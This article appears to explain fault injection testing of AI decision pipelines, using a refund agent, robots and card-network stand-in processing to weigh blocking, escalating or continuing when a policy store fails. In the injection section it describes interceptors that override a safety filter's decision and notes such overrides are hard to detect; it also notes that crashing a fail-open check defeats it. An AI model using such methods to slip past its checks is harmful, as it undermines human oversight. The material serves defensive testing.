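# Fault injection testing of AI decision pipelines: whether systems block or escalate when a part fails

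## What is an AI decision pipeline, and how can its parts fail?

An AI decision pipeline is the chain of software and people that turns a request into an action, with an AI model making or proposing the decision. Before the model's output can move money or change a record, other parts have to work: a database of rules, a filter that screens the output, the tools through which the model acts, a log, and usually a channel to a person who can decide the hard cases. In fault injection testing, engineers deliberately break one of these parts while a decision is under way and observe whether the system stops the action, hands it to a person, or continues despite the fault.

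A shop can have an excellent model and sensible rules and still pay out money it never meant to pay, because the database holding the rules went down. Engineers have injected faults into computers for decades, so most of the vocabulary is old. The newer part is the agent, a language model that acts by calling tools over several steps. When a tool breaks, an ordinary program follows the instructions its programmers wrote for that case, but an agent receives the error message as more text, and what it does next is much harder to predict.

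### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can propose refunds. The shop's rules are short. Refunds under $1,000 may go ahead, refunds of $1,000 or more need a supervisor, and nobody gets a second refund on the same order. A case then runs like this:

1. **Request.** A customer writes that a $400 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the money back.
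2. **Proposal.** The model reads the message, looks up the order and proposes an action: pay $400 back to the customer's card.
3. **Reading the rules.** The pipeline fetches the refund rules from the policy store, the database that holds them.
4. **Policy check.** A separate piece of software compares the proposal with the rules and returns "allow", "refuse" or "refer to a human".
5. **Payment.** If the answer is "allow", the pipeline calls the payment service and $400 leaves the shop's account. This is the commit, the moment at which the action takes effect outside the pipeline.
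6. **Record.** The pipeline writes to a log what it did and on what grounds.
7. **Referral.** If the answer in step 4 is "refer", the pipeline holds the refund and puts the case in a supervisor's queue instead of paying.

A dependency is anything the pipeline needs but does not contain. Examples are the policy store, the payment service, the network that connects the pipeline to them, and the supervisor, who may be unavailable.

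Commercial products already work much like this. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a policy check for agents on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a check that sits outside the agent's code, intercepts each tool call and compares it with stored policies. In AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, developers set up a refund tool and one rule permitting refunds under $1,000, then send two requests. The policy engine allows a $500 refund and denies one for $2,000, and the service logs its decisions. The tutorial has no counterpart to step 7, since the engine returns only "allow" or "deny". AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the engine evaluates the rules, which are written in a language called Cedar. The engine denies an action if any matching rule forbids it. Otherwise, it allows the action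 if a matching rule permits it and denies it if no rule matches.

### Faults, failures and the three responses

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, using definitions for computing in general from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state. A failure occurs when an error causes the system to deliver incorrect service, though an error may never have a visible effect outside the system.

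Suppose an employee updating the policy store types a limit of $10,000 instead of $1,000. The wrong limit is a fault. It is dormant, and does no harm, while customers ask for $40 or $400. When a customer asks for $4,000, the policy check uses the wrong limit and returns "allow", which is an error. The shop then pays without asking a supervisor, which is a failure. Dormant faults are easy to create. In one AWS worked example, the business requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule permits only amounts below 500. The mistake would show only when a customer asked for exactly $500 and was refused.

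The failure of one part is a fault for any part that depends on it. If a disk breaks inside the policy store and the store stops answering, the broken disk is the fault and the missing answer is the failure. For the refund pipeline, which depends on the store, the missing answer is the fault. Testers can therefore imitate the store's failure at the point where the pipeline connects to it, without breaking a disk, and the effect on the pipeline will be the same.

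If the policy store stops responding while the $400 refund is waiting for its check, the pipeline can do one of three things. It can block, also called failing closed, which means it takes no action and the customer gets no money for the time being. It can carry on, or fail open, by skipping the check and paying. Or it can escalate by holding the payment and handing the decision to a supervisor. An escalated case joins the same queue as the ordinary referrals in step 7. Those referrals have already been checked and found to be too large, but the supervisor has to check an escalated case from scratch. The best response depends on how bad a wrong payment would be compared with a late one.

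In the coffee machine example, a bad response can also go unnoticed. The rules allow a $400 refund, so a pipeline that continues without them still produces the correct payment. Only a larger claim, or a second claim on the same order, would reveal the problem.

### How a dependency fails, and for how long

A policy store can fail the refund agent in at least six ways.

| Way of failing | What the pipeline gets when it asks for the refund limit |
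|---|---|
| Crash | The store has stopped running, and the connection breaks or never opens |
| Delay | The correct limit, $1,000, but 30 seconds late |
| Silence | Nothing at all; the request hangs |
| Error message | A reply that the store cannot answer |
| Wrong value | A limit of $1,400 |
| Out-of-date value | A limit of $2,000, which was correct until last week |

Delay and silence are timing failures, while a wrong or out-of-date value is a content failure. A crash can look like silence or an error message to the caller, depending on whether anything is still running that can reply. During a silence, the caller can't tell a crashed data store from a very slow one, so programmers set a time limit on the request, after which the pipeline treats the silence as an error.

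For agents, a more useful division is between loud and quiet faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) defines a loud fault as one that shows the agent an error message and a quiet fault as one that returns a normal-looking result. To create quiet faults, the experimenters let a tool call succeed and then altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping one item from a list. The $1,400 limit in the table is a fault of this size. It looks normal because it is a number, it arrives on time, and a shop could well have such a limit.

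Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, give some idea of how common each type is. They studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling external tools, and collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects. A language model sorted the threads, and two researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the 14,829 failures the model found, 10,393 were explicit error messages, 2,141 were wrong results in a valid format, 1,217 were silences, and 233 were delays.

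These figures count complaints, though, and a user who gets a slightly wrong number instead of an error message may never notice. The true share of quiet faults is therefore probably higher than the one in seven they suggest.

Retrying a call, the usual remedy for a fault, does not help when the data is out of date, because the second call is likely to return the same old value. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replayed identical faults to five agents with and without various repairs. For the weakest agent, retrying raised the success rate on timeouts from as little as 30 percent to 100 percent. With stale data, the same agent succeeded in three or four cases out of ten, whichever repair was used.

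How long a fault lasts matters as much as its type. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three durations:

- A transient fault is brief and goes away without help. The store drops one request and answers the next.
- An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, like a loose cable.
- A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody repairs it.

In older work, Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to include transient physical faults and software faults that engineers cannot reliably reproduce. In the set of faults that Iannillo and colleagues compiled from the threads, 91.3 percent were permanent, 8.0 percent intermittent and under 1 percent transient. Few people report a request that worked on the second try, and Iannillo and colleagues warn that public bug reports over-represent persistent problems.

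Faults differ in how long they last, which affects whether retrying can help. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, gives every fault a probability, an effect on the tool's response and a label for whether a retry can succeed. A retry makes sense when a service is rejecting requests because too many arrived at once, since the service will recover. Retrying won't help if the provider has suspended the shop's account. In the refund pipeline, a transient fault in the policy store delays a customer by a second or two. If the fault is permanent, every refund request, valid or not, gets whatever response the programmers chose for a missing check.

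### Where fault injection came from

The first fault injectors worked on hardware. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes probes that forced extra current into a chip's pins, and sockets that sat between a chip and its circuit board and changed the signals passing through. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation, and compared it with the other to see which bits had flipped. Researchers also used a French tool called Messaline, which injected faults through the pins, in experiments on a computerized railway interlocking, the system that keeps trains off conflicting routes. Later researchers used software to overwrite memory or fake disk errors. This method needed no expensive equipment and could target a single application, but it could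 inject faults only into parts of the machine that software can access.

Internet companies took up the idea for a different reason. They had thousands of machines, and some were always breaking. Google's reliability engineers founded DiRT, a disaster recovery testing programme, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It grew into an annual companywide exercise lasting several days, which Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines while they are serving real customers. It runs during working hours so that engineers are there to respond. In *The Netflix Simian Army*, Izrailevsky and Tseitlin (2011) announced a family of such tools, but acknowledged that much of it was still an aspiration. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) set out principles for the practice in *Chaos Engineering*.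 By then Netflix was also rehearsing the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region once a month.

In a chaos experiment, engineers write down what they expect to happen before they inject a fault. Basiri and colleagues illustrate this with Netflix's bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The engineers first choose a measure of the system's normal state, the number of videos that customers start each second. They expect this number to stay steady without the bookmark service. They then pick a small percentage of users and divide them into two groups. They make every request to the bookmark service fail for one group and leave the other alone. After a while they compare the two groups, and if video starts have dropped in the one without bookmarks, they have found a weakness.

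The small percentage is meant to limit the damage. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the field's short manifesto, makes this the duty of the engineer who runs the experiment. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* gives the extreme example of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which began with a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps.

The same plan fits the refund agent, but with a different measure of normal operation. When bookmarks fail, Netflix can start the film from the beginning and only mildly annoy the viewer, so its measure counts carrying on as success. If a shop measured refunds per minute, a pipeline that paid everyone while the policy store was down would score highly. The shop has to define normal as something like "no payment leaves without a completed check". The engineers would then cut off the policy store for a few test accounts and see whether that stays true.

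### Why ordinary tests leave the matter open

Programmers mostly test what Basiri and colleagues call the "happy path", a run of the program in which nothing goes wrong. They cite a study in which 92 percent of catastrophic system failures came from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. Happy-path tests miss these mistakes because the code that handles a broken dependency does not run while the dependency works.

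Suppose the shop's policy check starts with the answer "allow" and changes it only after it receives rules that disallow the refund. While the policy store is up, the check always receives the rules, so it allows a $400 refund, refers a $4,000 refund to a supervisor, and passes every test the shop runs. If the store goes down, "allow" becomes the final answer and the pipeline pays the refund. Testing more refund amounts while the store is up would not reveal this flaw.

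*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) explains that protective mechanisms have design faults of their own, which cause trouble only when the mechanisms meet the faults they exist to handle. Engineers therefore have to supply those faults as test inputs. The two requests in AWS's refund tutorial, for $500 and $2,000, are sound tests of the rule, but both go to a running policy engine, so neither shows what would happen to a refund if the engine did not respond.

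## Should a system block, escalate or carry on when a dependency fails?

Before cutting off the policy store, a tester has to know which response counts as a pass. No single response is right for every action, so somebody has to choose one for each kind of action, preferably before an outage. The choice depends on what happens if the system does nothing.

### The case for blocking

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe a policy engine that checks each step an agent proposes against an organisation's rules before the step runs. The three work at Eindhoven University of Technology and at Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. If the engine goes down, the organisation must either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked. Where regulators require a guarantee that the rules are enforced, Kaptein and colleagues call blocking "the only acceptable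 default". They would put a time limit on each check, treat a late answer as a block, and use spare engines and health monitoring to keep such blocks rare.

They give the argument only a few lines, but their mathematics helps to explain it. Each rule returns a probability that the proposed action would break it, and the engine combines these into the probability *v* that the action breaks at least one:

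*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ)

Two rules returning 10 and 20 percent give *v* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. The organisation sets a risk budget, the expected number of rule-breaking tasks it will tolerate, and tries to get as much useful work from its agents as the budget allows. When the engine is down, the organisation can't calculate *v*, so it can't tell whether its agents are within the budget. If no human is available to check, only blocking keeps violations at a known level, which is zero.

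Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a simulated mobile robot arm with several layers of checks, removing one layer at a time. The full system intercepted 97.2 percent of unauthorised actions. Without the component that compares each request with the detailed rules, it intercepted 56.7 percent, so a robot that carried on after losing that component would let through about 43 in every 100 instead of 3. When the experimenters removed the monitor that watches actions in progress, the robot continued after every violation. The remaining layers did not make up for the missing one, but the experimenters generated the violations themselves, so the percentages may not hold for real robots.

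Security supplies another reason to block. If a crashed check lets everything through, anyone who can crash the check can get past it.

### Where stopping does harm

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an engine that blocks every task has no violations but produces nothing of value. The same is true of a system that fails closed, for as long as an outage lasts. During an eight-hour outage at a large Canadian payment processor in February 2019, all 600,000 card transactions failed to get approval, according to Visa's *Smarter STIP*. Most of them were presumably legitimate. Google decided after its own outage that one of its policy services should fail open.

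Stopping a machine that moves can be dangerous. The framework that Qin and colleagues built blocks by default if its checking layer crashes, but they warn that blocking may itself cause failures in time-critical operations. A robot holding a heavy object cannot simply drop it, and a robotaxi that stops in traffic becomes an obstacle. A robot also cannot always undo what it has started. In the simulation, attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3 percent of the time, partly because some actions could not be reversed.

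The fastest robot movements leave no time to consult an outside check, even when it works. Some motor-control loops run in less than a millisecond, or 1,000 microseconds. Qin and colleagues estimate that one call between software components on a real robot takes 100 to 500 microseconds, which could use half the cycle. They would leave reflexive collision avoidance to the robot's low-level controller or to hardware interlocks. These movements would then not depend on a policy check, so the designer would not have to decide how they should respond when one is missing.

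The two papers disagree less than their warnings suggest. Kaptein and colleagues limit their firmest claim to regulated deployments, and Qin and colleagues also chose to fail closed. The cases differ in whether doing nothing leaves the world in a safe state. A shop can pay a missed refund the next day, but a raised robot arm with a person underneath it may need attention sooner.

### Emergency actions, reduced limits and cached rules

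A system can refuse ordinary actions during an outage and still keep a few protective ones available. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes this for robots controlled by language models. A human operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times, and a gate checks every proposed action against it. If the mission has expired, the information about the robot's state is stale or the checking software crashes, the gate refuses ordinary actions and gives a reason code. The protective actions still available might let the robot stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a human for help. A separate policy, approved in advance, sets narrow conditions for using them. The gate has to sit on the only path to the motors, because the controller must never carry out the model's unchecked proposal if the gate crashes.

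Writing the narrow conditions is harder than listing the actions. In an early run of AuthGuard-R, the mission allowed the robot to return to base but omitted the intended condition that its battery be low. The gate therefore approved a return it should have refused. Even "stop" needs care, since an attacker who can fake a warning could keep a robot stopped indefinitely. A refund agent's emergency set might consist of freezing a suspicious account and alerting a supervisor. Neither action sends money, though wrongly freezing an account would still inconvenience its owner.

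Tighter limits let more of the ordinary work continue. In the robot framework, the policy check can return "modify" as well as "allow", "deny" or "escalate". With "modify", a request that would run unchanged in simulation runs on a real robot at lower speed, in a restricted corridor and with a compulsory safety margin. Qin and colleagues use "modify" while the check is working, but they also list switching to a lower-risk mode as one response to a failure. A shop could similarly cap each refund at $50 while its policy store is down. It would also need to cap the total, since a thousand bad $50 refunds cost as much as one of $50,000.

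Alternatively, the pipeline can keep its own copy of the rules, with an expiry date. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a gate that verifies the operator's signature once, stores the mission in protected memory and checks before each action that the mission is still fresh. This design is meant to save time, and the gate still refuses to act if it cannot read the registry of revoked missions. A shop might be more lenient and trust its copy of the refund rules for 24 hours after its last contact with the rule store.

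The expiry date limits how old a cached rule can get, but the rule can be wrong before it expires. If the shop lowered its refund limit because of a wave of fraud and the rule store failed before the pipeline fetched the change, the pipeline would keep using the old, higher limit for up to a day. Some rules also depend on facts that change with every payment. A cached copy can contain the rule against second refunds, but the pipeline still has to check whether the order has already been refunded.

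### Stand-in decisions

Card networks have long had to handle cases where the decision-maker does not respond. Normally the bank that issued a card approves or declines each purchase. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), if the bank's answer does not arrive within the required time, the request goes to Mastercard's Stand-In Processing Service or to another substitute the bank has named. The stand-in service decides on the bank's behalf. It can still verify the card's security codes, including the cryptographic code a chip produces, and it applies spending limits, including a daily total.

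The rules also make the bank liable for every transaction the stand-in service approves. The bank may set its limits higher than Mastercard's defaults but not lower, and it may decline all transactions only in special cases, such as when a range of card numbers is inactive or regulation prohibits stand-in processing. A cautious bank therefore cannot simply choose to fail closed.

Banks in Visa's network traditionally wrote fixed stand-in rules in advance. These rules tended to be cautious and treated all cards in the same number range alike, whatever their history. Visa puts the approval rate at 67 percent under stand-in processing, compared with 93 percent when banks answer for themselves. If the purchases were otherwise similar, then out of every 100 purchases, the stand-in rules declined at least 26 that the banks would have approved.

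In October 2020 Visa introduced a machine-learning model trained on billions of transactions to imitate each bank's decisions. Visa described the change as a move from rules for a whole card portfolio to decisions based on each cardholder's past purchases. The model agrees with the banks more than 95 percent of the time, but even a program that approved everything would agree with them about 93 percent of the time.

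Visa also found that the model's approval rate was, on average, within 1 percent of the banks' own, which suggests that wrong approvals and wrong refusals roughly cancel out. If the model disagrees with the bank on 5 purchases in 100, split evenly between the two kinds of mistake, it approves 2.5 of the 7 purchases the bank would have refused, more than a third. Many of these wrong approvals may cost little, since most refusals concern spending limits or low balances rather than suspected fraud. Still, anyone testing a stand-in needs to measure wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because a single agreement rate doesn't show how often the model makes the costliest mistakes.

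Mastercard now also offers stand-in decisions from a learned model that uses more than 200 variables. Banks can supply spending limits for individual cards in advance, which provides some of the facts that a cached rule lacks. They can also prepare different settings for planned maintenance and for unexpected events such as cyberattacks. Separate settings are sensible because bad requests are probably more common during an attack than during a planned software update.

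A stand-in helps only if it still works during the fault that disabled the original. A card network keeps its own transaction history, so it can still approve or decline a purchase when the bank's computers are down. A second language model would not help the shop if it read its rules from the same broken policy store.

The record should also show where each decision came from. Fiserv's *Stand-in Details*, documentation from a payment processor, lists one Visa code for when the stand-in system responded because the request timed out, another for when it responded because the bank was unavailable, and another for when the bank itself responded. With similar labels in its log, a shop could find every refund approved during an outage and recheck it afterwards.

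### What each response costs

Suppose a seller of industrial machinery uses a refund agent, and the agent's policy store fails. The seller's records suggest that its refund rules would have refused 0.5 percent of requests. Each bad refund costs $20,000, and each blocked request costs $40 in staff time and lost goodwill. Escalating a request costs $15 for the review and $10 for the delay, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the bad requests. These numbers are invented, but a real seller could estimate its own.

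| Response | Calculation | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.005 × $20,000 | $100 |
| Block | $40 for every request | $40 |
| Escalate | $15 + $10 + (0.005 × 0.10 × $20,000) | $35 |

Escalation is cheapest, though only by $5. If nobody is available to review requests, the seller must either carry on or block. Let *p* be the share of requests that are bad. Carrying on costs $20,000 × *p* and blocking costs $40, so blocking is cheaper when *p* is above 40 / 20,000, or 0.2 percent. With reviewers available, escalation costs $25 + $2,000 × *p* and is the cheapest response when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.75 percent. Below this range, carrying on is cheapest. Above it, blocking is cheapest because the bad requests that reviewers miss cost too much.

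Escalation is cheaper than blocking only if the wait is short. If the $10 represents a two-hour delay at $5 an hour, a three-hour delay costs $15 and brings the total to $40, the same as blocking. After that, escalation costs more than blocking, but it remains cheaper than carrying on until the wait reaches 15 hours.

Less careful reviewing has a similar effect. If reviewers catch 85 percent of bad cases instead of 90 percent, escalation again costs $40, even with the original two-hour wait. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too much context under time pressure may start approving cases without properly checking them.

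Carrying on becomes a better option when the seller can limit or recover its losses. If the seller can recover four-fifths of the money it wrongly pays out, each bad refund costs $4,000. Carrying on then costs $20 per request, compared with $27 for escalation and $40 for blocking. Reducing the refund limit to cap the loss from a bad refund at $500 raises the break-even rate between carrying on and blocking from 0.2 to 8 percent.

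The least reliable number in the calculation is *p*, because the seller measured it on ordinary days. Fraudsters who learn that the checks are off may send many more bad requests. If *p* rose to 2 percent, carrying on would cost $400 per request and escalation $65, while blocking would still cost $40. This is a good reason to block when nobody knows how an outage will change the requests. But blocking can cost more than $40 in a long outage, since a customer who would forgive an hour's delay may leave after a week. An average cost is also a poor guide if one mistake could bankrupt the seller or injure somebody.

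### Choosing by type of action

The arguments favour different responses depending on whether the action can be undone and how soon harm follows if nothing happens.

| Type of action | Case for blocking | Case against stopping | Cost comparison | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as store credit that the shop can cancel | Block if regulators require enforced rules | Carry on within reduced limits | Carry on if losses are small or recoverable | Kaptein and colleagues would block in regulated settings; card networks let a stand-in approve purchases |
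| Irreversible, such as a large transfer to an outside account | Block | Escalate, or let a stand-in approve small amounts | Escalate if review is quick and careful; otherwise block | Mastercard requires banks to accept stand-in approvals and any resulting losses; a bank free to choose might block |
| Time-critical, such as moving a robot arm away from a person | Block ordinary actions | Allow a pre-approved emergency action | Escalation loses its value within seconds | Qin and colleagues block by default but warn of the danger; Chepuri and Srivastava exempt emergency actions |

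Some actions belong in two rows. A transfer to a stranger's account may be both urgent and irreversible, but blocking it leaves the money where it is, so wrongly blocking it is usually safer than wrongly letting it through. The robot arm has no equivalent safe default, so its designers have to choose a safe movement in advance and make sure the robot can perform it without the failed part.

A tester could specify that if the policy store does not answer within two seconds, the shop's refund agent should pay nothing, put the request in the supervisor's queue and record the reason. If no supervisor has decided within three hours, the agent should refuse the request for now and tell the customer when to try again. The agent would then fail the test if it paid a $400 refund during the outage without a supervisor's approval, even if the customer deserved the money.

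## How is a fault injected while a decision is being made?

Testers inject a fault by putting a small program, called an injector, between the pipeline and a dependency such as the policy store. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The policy store might not fail by itself for a year, for example, and the failure would probably miss the few milliseconds that matter most.

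### How the injector works

An injector can be a wrapper, which is extra code around the function that makes a call, or a proxy, a separate program that relays the network traffic. Either way, it handles each call in four steps:

1. **See the call.** The pipeline asks the policy store for the refund rules, and the request reaches the injector first.
2. **Decide whether to interfere.** The injector compares the call with its instructions, such as "first read of the rules, test order 17 only".
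3. **Interfere or pass the call on.** It can drop the call, delay it, answer with an error, or forward it and alter the reply.
4. **Record what it did.** It notes the call, the fault and the time.

The rest of the pipeline runs the same code that it runs for customers.

*ReliabilityBench* makes the second step random. For each tool call, its injector draws a random number between 0 and 1 to select a fault or no fault. If it selects no fault, it calls the tool and returns the true result. If it selects a fault that a retry can fix, such as a timeout, it returns an error message without calling the tool. For any other fault, it calls the tool and changes the result. At the medium setting, 17.5 percent of calls get a fault and a quarter of those faults are timeouts, so about 4.4 percent of calls time out.

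This design can't imitate every timeout. The injector never forwards the call, so a payment that times out in the test was never made. A real payment service may make the payment but lose its reply, and a pipeline that retries could then pay twice. To create that fault, the injector has to forward the call and discard the reply.

The reverse fault is a false report of success. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, tested agents that change airline reservations. Their injector suppressed the change but still returned "success", and the agent could discover the problem only by reading the reservation again. *ADF-EA* (2026) describes a similar test in a simulated room, where the injector acknowledged a command to a cabinet but never forwarded it. For a refund, there are four combinations:

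| | The reply reports success | The reply is an error or never comes |
|---|---|---|
| The money left the account | Normal payment | Lost reply |
| The money did not leave | False success | Ordinary failed call |

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults at chosen points rather than at random. They placed interceptors between agents and their tools, models, safety filters and other agents. Each instruction specifies one of these boundaries, the input and the call in the sequence that trigger the fault, and the operation to perform. An interceptor can delay a reply, raise an error, swap in corrupted data or send a task to the wrong agent. It can also override a safety filter's decision, so that a request the filter should block goes ahead.

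In the refund pipeline, the equivalent would be changing "refer" to "allow" on a $4,000 claim. This is a harsher test than shutting down the policy store, because the pipeline receives no sign of a fault. It shows whether any later safeguard, such as a cap in the payment service, would stop the refund.

Zhang and colleagues kept the injector's record separate from the trace, the step-by-step log of each run, to test whether language models could diagnose the faults from the trace alone. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, picked the right fault out of ten types in only 24.8 percent of cases, and overridden safety filters were almost impossible to spot. A tester who lost the injector's record would therefore struggle to work out which fault had caused what. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) instead marks the affected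 step in the trace, which is easier for an engineer to read. The mark should be hidden from the agent, because an agent that reads "injected fault" may behave differently.

An attempt to inject a fault can fail, so some studies check that the fault took effect. He et al. count a run only if the agent received the faulty reply. Zhang et al. compared every faulty run with a clean run on the same input and looked for the expected difference. When they delayed a tool by about 15 seconds, calls took a median of 15.0 seconds longer. The same delay on messages between agents was much harder to detect because those steps also included the other agent's work. The time that work took varied so much that the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower.

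An injector at the boundary can imitate a broken dependency but not a programmer's mistake inside the policy check, so testers imitate that mistake by changing the source code. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) altered one function at a time in OpenStack, a system for running cloud data centres, and logged whether the altered code ran. In 6 of 122 runs it didn't. Those runs ended without trouble, but they don't show how OpenStack handles the fault.

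### Five places to kill the policy store

A kill point is a named place in the decision where the test stops a component. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length technical review, Jarmak (2026) proposes five kill points for the program that carries out an action, ranging from before it sends the request to after it has saved the result. The same approach works for a dependency. For example, the tester can kill the policy store while a $400 refund is in progress and leave the rest of the pipeline running.

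| Kill point | What the pipeline has by then | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before it reads the rules | A proposal | Pay nothing, queue the case for a supervisor and record why |
| 2. During the read | Some of the rules | Discard them and do the same as at point 1 |
| 3. After the read, before the verdict | All of the rules | Finish the check and act on the verdict |
| 4. After "allow", before payment | A verdict | Pay if the verdict is still valid; otherwise hold the case |
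| 5. After payment, before the record | A payment missing from the log | Record it and do not pay again |

The first point exposes the flaw described earlier, a policy check whose starting answer is "allow". The second exposes a subtler mistake, but only if the tester submits a repeated claim. Suppose the connection breaks after the store has sent the rule permitting refunds under $1,000 but before it has sent the rule against second refunds. A pipeline that treats this partial list as complete will refund the same coffee machine twice. Refusing whenever no rule matches, as AWS's policy engine does, would not help, because the permitting rule matches. The store could prevent the mistake by first sending the number of rules to expect.

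Losing the store at the third point should make no difference if the check already has all the data it needs. Holding the refund would be safe but unnecessary. If the check must read the store again to find out whether the order has already been refunded, the read isn't finished and the expected behaviour is the same as at point 2.

The fourth point needs a rule that a shop may never have written down. Normally only a few milliseconds separate the verdict from the payment, and holding the refund because the data store failed in between would be overcautious. But the gap can grow if the payment service is busy, or if the pipeline restarts and picks up the case two hours later. By then the verdict may be out of date, just as a cached rule can be.

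Jarmak describes a similar gap in software publishing, when a code repository changes after an agent's work has passed its tests but before the work is published. The system should detect that the tested version is no longer the latest, refuse to publish it and send the work back for testing. A pipeline that has lost its policy store can't check for a newer version, but it can check how old a verdict is. The shop could rule that a verdict is valid for 60 seconds, and only for the same order and amount. The tester would then run point 4 twice, first with one second between verdict and payment, then with two minutes. The pipeline should pay in the first run and hold the case in the second. Without such a rule, the tester could not tell whether paying was a pass or a failure.

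By the fifth point the money has been sent, so killing the policy store can't stop the payment. If the log runs on a different server, the pipeline should still write its record there. If the log and the policy store share a server, the kill disables both, and the pipeline has to keep the record elsewhere until the server is running again.

Real systems can fail when a crash falls between two steps like these. In *Common Data Guided Crash Injection for Cloud Systems*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for crashes between two operations that store the same data in different places. One of their examples is from ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers coordinate. A server joining the group saves a snapshot of its data, then writes a number that is also in the snapshot to a separate file. If it crashes between the two, the numbers disagree and the server can't restart until someone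 repairs it.

More generally, the moments around reads and writes are promising times to inject a fault. In *CrashTuner*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied 116 known bugs in how four distributed systems recover from crashes. They found that a crash easily triggered such bugs if it came just before the system read, or just after it wrote, variables describing things like which machines and tasks were active. By aiming crashes at those moments, they found 21 new bugs in five systems in 35 hours of testing.

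### Why random timing wastes most of the kills

Some kill points are open only very briefly. Suppose a refund decision lasts 400 milliseconds, of which the gap between "allow" and payment takes up 5. If the tester kills the store at a random moment in the decision, the chance of hitting the gap is 5/400, or 1.25 percent. The chance of hitting it at least once in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0125)ⁿ

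For a 95 percent chance, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9875, or about 238.2, so the tester needs 239 kills. If each takes a minute, including the restart, the kills for one of the five points take about four hours.

A shorter series could miss the flaw, because after 100 random kills there is still a 28 percent chance that none has hit the gap. If none has, and the pipeline handles the other moments correctly, the tester will see 100 passes without having tested the flaw.

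A timer can't reliably inject a fault into a short gap in the decision process because run times vary. If the decision takes 380 milliseconds on one run and 420 on the next, a gap near the end can move by several times its own length. Jarmak objects that a kill timed for roughly two seconds into a step tests whatever the computer happens to be doing at that moment.

The better method is a barrier, a named place in the code where the program pauses, signals the injector and waits for permission to continue. For point 4, the pipeline would pause as soon as it received "allow". The injector would kill the policy store, confirm that it had stopped and release the pipeline. Every run that reached the barrier would then test the right interval, so one kill would replace 239.

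In the tool that Gao and colleagues built, a server that has finished the first of two related operations reports to the injector and waits before starting the second. The injector kills the first server to report and lets any later ones continue. Because the system doesn't follow the same path every time, the tool tries up to five times to trigger each crash. The method found six bugs in three widely used systems. There were hundreds or thousands of crash points to try, and the test runs took between 56 and 264 hours per workload.

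Pausing can also distort a test. If it takes three seconds to kill the store, the 5-millisecond gap grows to three seconds, and an unrelated time limit may expire. The tester can check for this by pausing at the same barrier for three seconds without killing anything. If the refund still goes wrong, the pause caused the failure.

Jarmak recommends two further checks. The first is to confirm from the killed process's exit status that it died in the intended way. If it finished normally, the trial is invalid. The second is to run a deliberately naive system that ought to fail. For the refund agent, this could be the policy check that starts with "allow", with the store killed at point 1. If that version doesn't pay, the kill may have missed, or the test equipment may be blocking the payment.

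The injector also must not help the system by giving it information it would lack in a real outage, such as confirmation after a restart that the payment had gone through. Jarmak's evidence for careful placement comes mainly from databases, file systems and cluster controllers, not agents, but in both cases a randomly timed fault is unlikely to land in a short interval.

### Choosing where to strike

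The number of possible tests grows quickly when several parts can fail together. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues faced this problem at Netflix, as described in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016). In slides about the work, Alvaro and Andrus say there were about 100 services. If each can either work or fail, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Random tests are unlikely to find a failure that needs one particular combination. Engineers can instead guess where their own services are weak, but then each service needs an expert who has time to do this.

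Netflix adapted a method that Alvaro had introduced with other colleagues in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015). The method works backwards from a good outcome to identify what produced it and what else could have produced it. It then searches for sets of faults that would remove all of these routes to the outcome.

Take the outcome "a $4,000 refund does not go out without approval". Suppose the policy check (C) can read its rules from the main store (M) or a backup (B), and the payment service has its own cap (P), which refuses any unapproved refund over $3,000. The outcome has support as long as this expression is true:

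P or (C and (M or B))

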